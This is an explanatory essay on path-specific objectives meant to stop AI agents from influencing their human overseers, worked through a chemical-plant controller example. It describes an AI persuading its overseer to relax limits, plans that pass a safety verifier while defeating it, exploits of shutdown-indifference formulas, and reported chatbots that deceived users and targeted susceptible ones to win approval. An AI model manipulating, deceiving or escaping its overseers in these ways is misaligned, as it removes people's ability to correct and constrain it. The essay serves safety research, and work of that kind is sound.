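# Path-specific objectives that ignore effects flowing through human overseers

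## An agent that can change the people who set its limits

A path-specific objective scores an AI system's actions only by the effects that follow chosen causal paths. Researchers have proposed such objectives for systems under human supervision, which can raise their scores by changing what their supervisors believe or decide. An objective that excludes effects through the supervisors gives the system no credit for influencing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) sets out a general form of the proposal, combining influence diagrams, a tool from decision analysis, with the theory of path-specific effects that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001.

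Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant. A human engineer, the overseer, sets a limit on how many tonnes the plant may produce each day and reviews the limit once a month. The plant always produces up to the limit, but some of the product fails inspection, so the designers score the system by the tonnes that pass. The system controls temperatures and flow rates, and it also writes the reports that the overseer reads before each review. It can therefore raise its score either by tuning the process so that less of the product fails inspection or by writing reports that lead the overseer to raise the limit.

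Leaving the overseer out of the scoring formula does not protect her. The number of tonnes that pass depends on the limit, the limit depends on how safe she believes the plant to be, and her belief depends partly on the reports. Training that reinforces whatever raises the tonnage will reinforce a persuasive report as readily as a better temperature setting. If tuning can recover a few per cent of the product while a relaxed limit would add a third, training will favour the persuasive report. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that dropping part of the world from the reward is not enough when that part interacts with things the reward does measure. Here that part is the human state, meaning the overseer's beliefs, preferences and decisions, including the limit.

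Designers might then subtract points for bad influence on the overseer, but it is hard to define, because the agent's reports ought to change her mind. She may be right to raise the limit if the plant has new relief valves, and if a pipe has corroded, the agent should tell her so that she can lower it. Subtracting points whenever she raises the limit would penalise the agent for accurately reporting that the plant has become safer. Designers could instead penalise it for giving her false beliefs, but they would need an independent measure of the plant's safety, and if they had one they would hardly need her judgement.

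Farquhar and colleagues point out that there may be no defensible ranking of a person's beliefs or preferences, or there may be one that the designers cannot describe reliably. A penalty on influence can also fail because the influence disables it. Their example is a system that modifies the mechanism computing its reward, after which the mechanism may no longer penalize the modification. In the plant, an overseer misled by the reports will not mark them as misleading. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence.

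### An experiment with simulated users

None of this shows that training would find the route through a person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a related question on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They trained a chatbot on the approval of users simulated by other language models.

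The team built four kinds of conversation, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts in total: a therapy-style chat, a booking service whose booking tool always failed, advice on whether to try something risky, and political questions. They scored each conversation using the simulated user's ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as "thumbs up" and the worst-scoring sixteenth as "thumbs down". The researchers trained the chatbot on those labels, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training almost entirely prevented harmful behavior in these settings.

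Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through. In the therapy chats, the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it to those users while treating the rest properly. In an online summary with the same title, the team adds that susceptible users were harmed about as much whatever their share of the population. In these runs, the chatbot used descriptions of each user's character to identify the susceptible ones. In a separate test with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the researchers made the opening messages identical, so that only the conversation could reveal who was susceptible. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

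A result from Williams and colleagues bears directly on penalizing bad influence. They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned instead to talk users out of wanting the booking. The filtering model missed many of these conversations, even though its instructions explicitly said that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

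The experiment only partly resembles an agent influencing its overseer. The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some features of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a tool that never works. They claim that such behaviour can emerge, but don't estimate how often it would. They also prefer the term "feedback gaming" to "tampering", because most of the chatbot's tactics exploited users as they already were and did not change them in a lasting way. The advice task is the closest to the plant. The chatbot's messages made users more likely to take the risky action, and users who took it went on to give higher ratings, so a human decision linked the chatbot's output to its reward. But no user in the experiment set a limit on the chatbot. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so slow persuasion over many reviews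 remains untested.

### A specification that people can revise

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that seek a guarantee of safety before a system acts. Each approach has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world outside it, including what the designers are uncertain about. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either as a formal proof or as a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, which in many cases will mean modelling people. Since an accurate and readable model of a person may be unachievable, the paper suggests that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for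 each person, and that the verifier check the system against all of them.

For the plant, a natural specification is that production never exceeds the limit in force. But the overseer can revise that limit, so the world model has to include it as a variable, alongside the temperatures and pressures, and represent what changes it, including the system's own reports. Suppose the system plans to send the overseer persuasive reports for six months, then increase production by a third once she raises the limit. Production never exceeds the limit in force, so even a perfect verifier will certify the plan, although the limit no longer constrains the system. Checking the plan against a wide range of overseers does not help, because it meets the specification whether she turns out to be gullible or stubborn.

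Designers could instead write today's figure into the specification as a constant. This closes the gap until the figure turns out to be wrong and someone has to approve a new one, perhaps relying on the system's reports to do so. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that the risk criteria in a specification should ideally come from collective deliberation, which increases the number of people whose opinions affect the system's constraints. They also mention a very conservative possible specification, which requires that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. A plant controller could not do its work under that rule. Requiring only that it have no incentive to influence its overseer might be workable, but a verifier would need a mathematical definition of "incentive" to check this.

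### Causal graphs, equations and interventions

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds such a definition from causal models. A simplified version of the plant is enough to show its parts.

Start with a causal graph, a drawing in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Four variables will do:

- A, the system's action: either tune the process or write persuasive reports.
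- S, the state of the process: the share of production that passes inspection.
- Z, the human state, reduced here to the limit the overseer sets.
- U, the tonnes that pass, which is what the designers reward.

Arrows run from A to S and from A to Z, and then from S to U and from Z to U. A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms, written ε, stand for everything outside the model, and they are independent of one another. One of the overseer's might be a phone call from a regulator. For the plant, with A still open:

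S = f(A, ε₁)

Z = g(A, ε₂)

U = S × Z

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(Z=100), the limit is 100 tonnes whatever the reports contain, because the intervention removes the arrow from A to Z. If we instead observe a day on which the limit is 100, we can infer something about the reports that led to it.

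The potential response of a variable is the value it takes under an intervention while the noise stays the same. Write Z(persuade) for the limit the overseer would set after persuasive reports, and Z(tune) for the limit she would set if the system only tuned the process. At most one of these limits comes about in any given month, but the model assigns a value to both. It also assigns values to mixtures such as U(tune, Z(persuade)), the tonnage from a tuned process under a limit that only persuasion would have produced. Computing this value means finding Z as if A were "persuade", finding S as if A were "tune", and multiplying the two. Everitt and colleagues call such an expression a nested counterfactual. Their example is the number of clicks from a user who sees one post while holding the opinion that a different post would have given them.

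A structural causal model does not represent an agent making choices. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that does so by marking some nodes as decisions and others as utilities. In the plant example, A is the decision, U is the utility, and S and Z are ordinary nodes. A decision node has no equation until the agent, the system that makes the choice, adopts a policy, which is a rule that takes what the agent can observe and returns an action. An optimal policy maximises expected utility. Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a system will do after training has optimised it for a given objective.

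### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could gain utility by influencing that variable as a means to its goal. The formal test takes the world as it is under an optimal policy and changes one thing. The variable X, and nothing else directly, takes the value it would have had under some action d. The incentive is present if, for every optimal policy,

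E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U],

where E stands for the expected value given what the agent observes when it decides.

In a plant where persuasion yields the most tonnage, the optimal policy is to persuade. If the process stays as it is under that policy, but the limit is the one the overseer would have set after ordinary reports, Z(tune), the tonnage falls. The two sides therefore differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the human state.

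If the numbers are changed so that tuning is the best option, the optimal agent never writes a persuasive report. But combining the tuned process with the limit that persuasion would have secured still raises the tonnage, so the two sides differ again and the incentive remains. The definition tests whether the agent would benefit from controlling Z if it could do so separately from its other effects. A record of good behaviour therefore does not show that the incentive is absent. The controller that tunes this year may do so only because tuning is still the better option, and it may turn to persuasion once the gains from tuning run out.

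Calculating expectations requires the equations, which designers seldom have, but the graph alone shows whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. "Admits" means that some choice of equations produces the incentive, though others may not. Without such a path, no equations can produce it, because either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. In the plant, the path is A → Z → U.

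Breaking the path from A through Z to U in the physical world is unattractive. To remove the arrow from A to Z, the plant's owners would have to keep the overseer ignorant of everything the system does. To remove the arrow from Z to U, they would need a limit that has no effect on production. But the designers choose how to compute the score, and they can compute it with a value of Z that does not depend on A. Everitt and colleagues propose a change of this type for a content recommender that earns reward for clicks. Posts that stir up strong emotions may make a user's clicks easier to predict, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. They would instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that the path to reward no longer runs through the user's altered opinions. The computer scientist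 Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, which in Everitt and colleagues' terms is an instrumental control incentive over the overseer's behaviour.

The criterion is reliable only if the graph is accurate. If the overseer also reads a maintenance log that the controller can edit, but the graph shows only the official reports, then deleting the arrow for the reports still leaves the controller able to influence the overseer through the log. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a path worth one tonne a year looks the same as a path worth a third of the plant's capacity. Finally, the theorem covers only one decision at a time. The usual way to handle a series of monthly reviews is to assume a policy for all later decisions and analyse the current one, so the answer depends partly on the policy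 assumed.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A designer worried about an agent influencing its overseer might try to keep the overseer's opinion constant, penalise the agent for changing it, or give the agent no reason to change it. These approaches lead to different behaviour, though they sound like more and less cautious versions of the same idea.

An agent whose objective is to keep the overseer's opinion constant has a strong incentive to control that opinion. If an inspector warns the overseer that the limit is too high, the agent scores better by persuading her to disregard the warning. In the diagram, Z now feeds directly into the utility, and the path from the decision through Z is still open. The agent now has an incentive to prevent changes in the overseer's opinion instead of causing them, which doesn't help a designer who wanted an independent overseer.

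A penalty that counts only the changes the agent itself causes would not reward it for fending off the inspector, but it would still reward silence. If the penalty measures distance from the overseer's present opinion, a truthful report of a corroded pipe is penalized as much as a misleading report that shifts her opinion equally far, so the agent does best to leave both out. If the penalty is small, a large enough gain in tonnage outweighs it, and the agent still benefits from persuading her.

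To give the agent no reason to change the overseer, designers score every action as if the limit were what it would have been under some default, such as ordinary reporting. The agent then gains nothing by persuading the overseer or by keeping her from changing her mind. It can still respond to her, so if she lowers the limit after the inspector's visit, it works under the lower limit. Farquhar and colleagues pursue this aim, which they explicitly distinguish from trying not to influence the delicate part of the world and from trying to hold it constant.

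The approach has an inherent weakness, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with no incentive to influence the overseer may still influence her as a side effect of pursuing something else. Because a controller's reward doesn't depend on her opinion, it has no reason to avoid damaging that opinion. Its reports might grow so long and technical that she stops reading them closely and approves a dangerous limit, even though the objective never rewarded that outcome. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their safety claim to cases where the human state is "stable", meaning that effects the agent has no incentive to cause are unlikely to harm it.

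## Writing an objective that leaves out one causal path

Designers who want to score the plant controller with a limit that doesn't depend on its action must specify which limit to use and how to calculate with it. In a simple example, the limit is either strict or lax, and the controller has four options: report plainly and change nothing else, improve the process, write persuasive reports, or build spare capacity.

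The table gives the daily output that passes inspection, in arbitrary units, and replaces the earlier equation U = S × Z. Persuasion reduces output somewhat because it diverts the controller's effort from the process to the reports. Building spare capacity takes equipment out of use during the work, and the added capacity is useful only under a lax limit.

| Action | Output, strict limit | Output, lax limit | Chance of a lax limit | Expected output |
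|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report plainly | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Improve the process | 13 | 23 | 0.1 | 14 |
| Persuade | 8 | 18 | 0.9 | 17 |
| Build spare capacity | 7 | 30 | 0.1 | 9.3 |

Persuasion has an expected output of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 18 = 17, the highest of the four, so a controller trained on output will persuade. But persuasion yields less than plain reporting under either a strict or a lax limit, so its whole advantage comes from changing which limit applies.

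### Total, direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists already needed to split effects this way. Smoking may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure and partly by other routes, and a researcher may want to know how much the other routes contribute. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), James Robins and Sander Greenland showed that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), Robins and Richardson trace the "pure direct effect" to that paper. In the smoking example, this is the effect smoking would have on heart attacks if it did not affect blood pressure.

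The same quantity goes by the name "natural direct effect" in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which defines it for any structural causal model, along with a matching indirect effect. Both compare an action with a reference action, here plain reporting. As before, U(persuade, Z(plain)) stands for the output if the controller persuades while the limit is the one that the overseer would have set after plain reports. The three effects of persuasion are then:

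Total effect: E[U(persuade)] − E[U(plain)] = 17 − 11 = +6

Natural direct effect: E[U(persuade, Z(plain))] − E[U(plain)] = 9 − 11 = −2

Natural indirect effect: E[U(plain, Z(persuade))] − E[U(plain)] = 19 − 11 = +8

A persuading controller has an output of 9 under the limits that plain reporting brings (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18). A plainly reporting controller has an output of 19 under the limits that persuasion brings (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20). Persuasion therefore gains 8 through the overseer and loses 2 by taking effort from the process.

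Pearl contrasts the natural direct effect with the controlled direct effect, which fixes the intermediate variable at a value the analyst picks. His example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If the analyst fixes aspirin at an effective dose, the treatment helps, but the natural direct effect is zero because without treatment this patient takes no aspirin. In the plant, building spare capacity has a controlled direct effect of −3 under a strict limit and +10 under a lax one. Its natural direct effect is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 10 = −1.7, an average weighted by how often each limit would follow plain reporting. Designers who use the natural direct effect don't have to pick a single limit for the overseer.

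Another of Pearl's cases is closer to what the plant's designers want. A drug gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the manufacturer asks whether the drug would still work if it caused no headaches. To answer this, the manufacturer needs to disable only the path from the drug to the headache. Setting every patient's headache to zero would also remove headaches that have other causes. The designers likewise want a calculation that removes only the controller's influence on the overseer, so that she still responds to regulators, accidents and her own second thoughts.

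The direct effect of −2 and the indirect effect of +8 add up to the total effect of +6 because a lax limit is worth ten units whether the controller persuades or reports plainly. When the limit's value depends on the action, the two effects don't add up to the total. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from persuading back to plain reporting, and that this reduces to a sum in linear models. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines the indirect effect differently, as E[U(persuade)] − E[U(persuade, Z(plain))] in the plant's notation, so the two effects add up to the total in every model. In the plant example, this definition also gives an indirect effect of 17 − 9 = 8.

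The difference would matter to a designer who calculated ordinary output and then subtracted Pearl's indirect effect. Suppose the controller could both persuade the overseer and build spare capacity, producing 5 units under a strict limit and 28 under a lax one. Its expected output would be 25.7. Pearl's indirect effect would still be 8, because it measures the effect of the changed limit using the output levels of plain reporting. Subtracting it leaves 17.7, which is more than the 14 from improving the process, so the controller would still persuade the overseer. The subtraction misses the extra value that a lax limit has for a plant with spare capacity. If the designer instead calculated output directly, with the limit as it would be after plain reporting, the combined action would score only 7.3 and rank last.

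### Choosing which arrows carry the effect

Splitting an effect into two parts is enough when the controller can influence the overseer only through its reports. If she also inspects the process, the graph gains an arrow from S to Z, and the action affects the limit through both the reports and the condition of the plant. Designers may want to leave out either route or both, and Pearl's path-specific effect lets them decide this for each arrow.

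Defining a path-specific effect starts with marking the arrows that may carry it. These arrows form an edge-subgraph, which is the original graph with some arrows missing. In each of the model's equations, inputs along marked arrows take the values that the new action produces, while inputs along unmarked arrows take the values they would have had under the reference action, with the noise unchanged. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the new action in this modified model. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) describes the same operation as setting the source of a path to a value only for the purposes of that path.

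Take plain reporting as the reference and call the new action a. If the designers leave out only the arrow from the action to the overseer, her equation becomes

Z = g(plain, S(a), ε₂).

In this calculation she reads plain reports but inspects the process as action a leaves it. A controller that makes the plant safer gets credit if her inspection then leads her to relax the limit. If the designers also leave out the arrow from the process to the overseer, the equation becomes

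Z = g(plain, S(plain), ε₂) = Z(plain),

and no change in her limit earns the controller anything.

In the second case, S has two values within one calculation. The output depends on S(a), the process as the controller has changed it, while the overseer inspects S(plain), the process as it would have been without that change. No run of the plant could contain both, which makes the quantity hard to estimate. Holding S at a single value would avoid this, but it would also remove the reward for improving the process. Pearl makes the more general point that an analyst cannot isolate indirect effects by holding variables constant, because the variables on the chosen path have to change to transmit the effect.

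### From an effect to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn this measure into something an agent can maximise. Their Definition 5.1 scores an action by its path-specific effect on utility:

score(a) = SE(a, ā; U, ε), along G′, in the model M with later actions following π.

SE is Pearl's path-specific effect, ε is the noise, and M is the causal influence diagram together with its equations. The designers also supply the edge-subgraph G′ of permitted arrows, the default action ā, and a policy π for any decisions still to come. When there is only one decision, π has no effect.

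Proposition 1 covers the case in which G′ contains no route from the action to the human state. The score is then

score(a) = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā).

The second term is the same for every action, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged. The agent maximises expected utility with the human state set to the value it would have had under the default action.

With plain reporting as the default, the values are 11 for plain reporting, 14 for improving the process, 9 for persuading and 9.3 for building spare capacity. The choice of default needs its own justification. Persuading is the only action in the table that alters the chance of a lax limit, so only its value has changed, and the controller now chooses to improve the process.

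Farquhar and colleagues first prove the formula by applying Pearl's definition. No permitted path leads from the action to Z, so every equation that takes Z as an input uses Z(ā), and the total effect in the modified model is the utility calculated with Z(ā) minus the utility of the default. They then prove the claim about incentives with Everitt and colleagues' path criterion. G′ has no directed path from the decision through Z to the utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive over Z in G′. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real plant is also optimal for ordinary utility in the modified model, so its incentives follow from G′, where it cannot affect the overseer.

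The proof does not cover side effects on the overseer, and it assumes that training has produced an agent that is optimal for the new score. It does not apply to an agent that only approximately maximises the score, or to one that learned some other goal with similar results in training.

Setting the limit to Z(ā) removes the losses that come through the overseer as well as the gains. Suppose the controller can run the reactors above their rated temperature, producing 16 units under a strict limit and 26 under a lax one, but the overseer would certainly close the plant when she found out. Overheating would then have an expected output of zero, so a controller trained on ordinary output would leave the temperature alone. The path-specific objective keeps the limit as it would have been after plain reporting, so overheating scores 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 26 = 17, more than improving the process. The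 overseer can still close the plant, but that prospect no longer deters the controller. The designers would have to rule out overheating in some other way, such as a penalty on temperature.

### Intervening on the limit instead of conditioning on it

The formula sets the limit by intervention. A designer might instead condition on the limit, calculating the expected output given a strict limit and given a lax one, then weighting each by that limit's probability under plain reporting. For the four actions in the table, this gives the same numbers. Once the controller has chosen one of them, nothing that affects the output also affects the limit, so learning the limit reveals nothing else about the plant. The two methods give different results when the controller can create such a connection.

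Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, found the problem while trying to write a utility function that would leave an agent indifferent to whether anyone pressed its shutdown button. They proved that, under their construction, the agent chooses its first action as if maximising expected utility conditional on the button staying unpressed. In their example, the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then an unpressed button implies heads, and the conditional expectation rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't change the odds of heads. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but left that for later work.

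Conditioning also appears in a formula that Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, proposed in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016). An ordinary agent with background evidence e chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_b Σ_c u(c) P(c | b, a, e) P(b | a, e),

where c is the outcome, u(c) its utility, and b the value of the variable to be factored out. In the plant, b is the limit and c is the output. Armstrong replaced the last factor with P(b | e), which does not depend on the action being scored:

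Σ_b Σ_c u(c) P(c | b, a, e) P(b | e).

Because the limit actually depends on what the controller does, computing P(b | e) requires assuming a distribution over the controller's actions. That distribution has the same role as the default action in the path-specific objective. If the controller reports plainly under the assumed distribution, the formula gives 11, 14, 9 and 9.3 for the four actions, the same values as Proposition 1.

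Three years later, a comment on Armstrong's note described how an agent could exploit the formula. The agent enters a lottery and arranges for someone or something to press its shutdown button if it loses. P(b | e) doesn't change, because it ignores the agent's action. But an unpressed button now means the agent won, so the formula multiplies the jackpot by the assumed chance of an unpressed button, when the real chance of winning may be one in a million. The comment also claims that a great outcome becomes almost certain when the button is pressed. That can't be right, since the chances of winning in the two cases have to average out to the true odds, but the objection depends only on the unpressed case.

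The plant controller could do something similar with an experimental catalyst. Suppose a trial has a 1% chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces nothing, whatever the limit. The controller commits to sending persuasive reports if the trial fails and plain ones if it works. For simplicity, assume the overseer relaxes the limit only if the reports are persuasive. A strict limit then implies that the trial worked. Armstrong's formula gives the trial 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, against 14 for improving the process, although the trial's real expected output is 1.

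The designers can remove the gain by intervening on the limit. They replace P(c | b, a, e) with P(c | do(b), a, e), which cuts the connection the controller set up between the trial and the limit. A strict limit then gives no information about whether the catalyst worked, and the trial is worth 1 under either limit. The path-specific objective gives the same answer, because it takes the limit from a calculation in which the controller reports plainly and never runs the trial.

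The comment calls the exploit an "infinite improbability drive", after a fictional spaceship's engine. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* raises the same problem for a counterfactual meant to make an AI indifferent to which utility function humans choose for it. A designer may not notice the flaw when testing ordinary actions, because the two calculations agree on them. The flaw appears once the agent can make the overseer's decision depend on an event the agent cares about.

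### Decisions over many steps

The overseer reviews the limit every month, so an action can affect her through events that happen long afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues model this with a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. They divide the state at each step t into a delicate part, Z_t, and a robust part, S_t, which the agent may freely use as a means. In the plant, Z_t contains the overseer's beliefs and limit, and S_t contains temperatures, stocks, equipment and records. At each step, the agent observes both parts, takes action A_t and receives a reward. The utility is the sum of the rewards.

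This month's action, A₀, can affect her through this month's reports, along A₀ → Z₁. It can also change the operating record that she reads at the next review, along A₀ → S₁ → Z₂. Or it can change the process in a way that leads the controller to write a different report next month, along A₀ → S₁ → A₁ → Z₂. The number of routes grows with each step.

Proposition 1 therefore leaves out the arrows from an action to the next human state and from the robust state to the next human state, at the current step and every later one. It keeps the arrow from each human state to the next, so the overseer's opinion can still develop over time. It also keeps the arrows from the human state to the process, the rewards and the controller's later decisions, so the limits in the calculation still restrict what the plant produces.

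Leaving out only the first kind would not be enough. Suppose the controller can run the plant gently for a month, which lowers its score by 2 units, so that the operating record shows no alarms. This raises the chance of a lax limit next month from 0.1 to 0.6. A lax limit adds 10 units for a controller that reports plainly, so the expected gain is 5. If the designers leave out only the arrow from actions to the overseer, she still sees the quiet record in the calculation, and gentle running scores +3. If they also leave out the arrow from the robust state, she sees the record that the default would have produced, and gentle running scores −2. The objective then gives the controller no incentive to stage a quiet month, but it also excludes the gain from a lax limit that the controller's real performance justifies.

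For the later decisions, Farquhar and colleagues insert π, the policy that the agent currently expects to follow, so that the single-decision theorem applies. In a simulator, the score of a candidate action takes four steps to calculate:

1. Start from the process and the human state as they actually are.
2. Simulate the default action followed by π, and record the human state at each later step.
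3. Return to the starting point, keep the same noise, and simulate the candidate action followed by π. Wherever an equation calls for the human state, use the recorded value.
4. Add up the rewards from the second simulation.

In the second simulation, even the controller's later decisions respond to the recorded limits rather than those the candidate action would have caused. The next month, the controller repeats the procedure, starting from whatever limit is then in force.

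The scores also depend on π, which is part of both simulations. Suppose π has the controller persuade the overseer next month. The recorded limits are then mostly lax after that, whatever the controller does today. With a 0.9 chance of a lax limit, spare capacity yields 27.7 units a day and an improved process yields 22, so over a long enough period the controller scores higher by building spare capacity now. It gets no credit for the persuasion, and Proposition 1 still holds, but it is preparing to benefit from the persuasion that π has it carry out later. If π instead maximises the path-specific objective at every step, the controller has no incentive to persuade next month either, and in this example the forecast of lax limits disappears.

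## Deciding which effects on people to leave out

Proposition 1 holds for whatever variables the designers assign to Z, so they need another way to decide which variables belong there. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both "subtle" (hard to write a reward for) and "manipulable" (easily harmed by deliberate influence). Designers should cut the paths through any delicate variable, but doing so protects it only if it is also stable.

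Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also borrow computer security's distinction between protecting against accidents and protecting against attacks. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before they erase a code repository prevents accidents but doesn't slow down an attacker, while a secret password hinders both. Path-specific objectives suit states that resist accidents but not attacks, because these objectives remove the incentive to attack. Stability is hard to establish because no number of harmless behaviours proves it, though one ordinary behaviour with a bad outcome is enough to disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues call stability a matter of degree.

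### Why an overseer's state is hard to reward

Farquhar and colleagues list five sources of subtlety, and the plant's overseer could give rise to any of them:

- Not ordered: there may be no defensible ranking of the possible states. One overseer accepts a small risk of a leak to keep the town's main employer open and another refuses. The designers have no authority to score either attitude above the other.
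- Vague: a ranking may exist that the designers can't write down. Most engineers would want the overseer to be sceptical of the controller's reports without dismissing them, but few could say how sceptical.
- Unenforceable: influence on the state may disable the reward, as when a misled overseer rates the reports that misled her.
- Illegal: the law may forbid deliberate influence even where the reward is easy to write. Farquhar and colleagues give the market price of an asset as an example. If the overseer were a government inspector, the company could easily reward the controller for each permit she granted, but that might amount to improper influence on an official.
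- Structural: designers may leave a state unrewarded to preserve a division of roles, much as a judge may have to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. The overseer's approval is useful as a check only if the controller isn't working to obtain it.

### Which parts of the overseer to include

So far the human state has been a single limit. A real overseer has beliefs, values and limited attention, and she both writes constraints and approves individual requests. The table gives the test's answer for each part. These answers are judgements about this plant and could differ elsewhere.

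| Part of the human state | Subtle? | Manipulable? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the system | Yes, without an independent measure of the truth | Yes | Doubtful if the system is her main source |
| Values, such as how much risk she accepts | Yes | Yes, though probably more slowly | Probably, since many other people shape them |
| Attention | Yes: hours are easy to count, but not whether she spends them well | Yes | No: routine paperwork uses it up |
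| Written constraint | Yes: the figure is easy to read, but nobody knows the right one | Yes, through her or through the file | Only as stable as her beliefs |
| Approval decision | Yes: a reward for approval encourages the system to seek it | Yes | Only as stable as her beliefs and attention |

Suppose the designers put only the written constraint into Z. The overseer can also sign waivers that let the plant exceed the limit for a day, and a waiver adds the same ten units as a lax limit. Assume that the limit stays strict and that persuasive reports raise the chance of a waiver from 0.1 to 0.9. Persuasion then scores 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, while improving the process scores 13 + 0.1 × 10 = 14. The controller gains nothing by getting the limit relaxed, but it still persuades the overseer because that makes a waiver more likely.

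Putting all of her beliefs into Z closes both routes, since the calculation then uses the limits and waivers that would follow from plain reporting. It also removes the credit for useful influence. If the controller warns her about a failing pump that the default reports would have missed, and she orders a repair, the calculation still treats her as unaware of the fault. The controller gets no credit for the warning, so the objective gives it no reason to keep her informed.

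Designers may also struggle to say where the overseer's beliefs end. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a causal diagram needs clean boundaries between a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI system, and that people and machines may divide the world differently. For example, the overseer might follow, without thinking, a checklist she wrote on the controller's advice. If the designers class the checklist as one of the plant's records, the controller can still gain by shaping it.

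The division becomes harder when one person is both overseer and user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. Suppose an adult learner uses such a tutor and also decides how many hours a week it may schedule. The designers have to keep the effects that flow through her knowledge of algebra and ignore those that flow through her opinion of the tutor and of how much freedom it should have. But a student who notices that she is improving will naturally trust the tutor more.

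Farquhar and colleagues made a similar distinction in a simulated content recommender. They treated users' preferences as delicate but still counted effects through users' loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may fairly build loyalty by serving people well. An overseer's trust in a system resembles loyalty, but it also leads her to relax the system's limits. If designers treated trust the way the recommender treats loyalty, they would reward the plant controller for cultivating its overseer's trust.

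### How easily people change their minds

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how far deliberate persuasion moves such beliefs, using four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

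In the first two experiments, conversations with AI shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win £1,000. In the third experiment, AI beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth, participants received a £1 bonus and were invited to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

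This is strong evidence that people are open to deliberate influence, at least in text, but weaker evidence that they are easy to harm, because a participant who changed her mind may have learned something true. However, participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

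The experiments don't directly test stability, because the researchers instructed every AI persuader to persuade. They are still relevant because the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12, and this number closely tracked persuasiveness across the experimental conditions. A controller can send long reports full of claims without trying to persuade, so it could plausibly shift its overseer's beliefs by accident.

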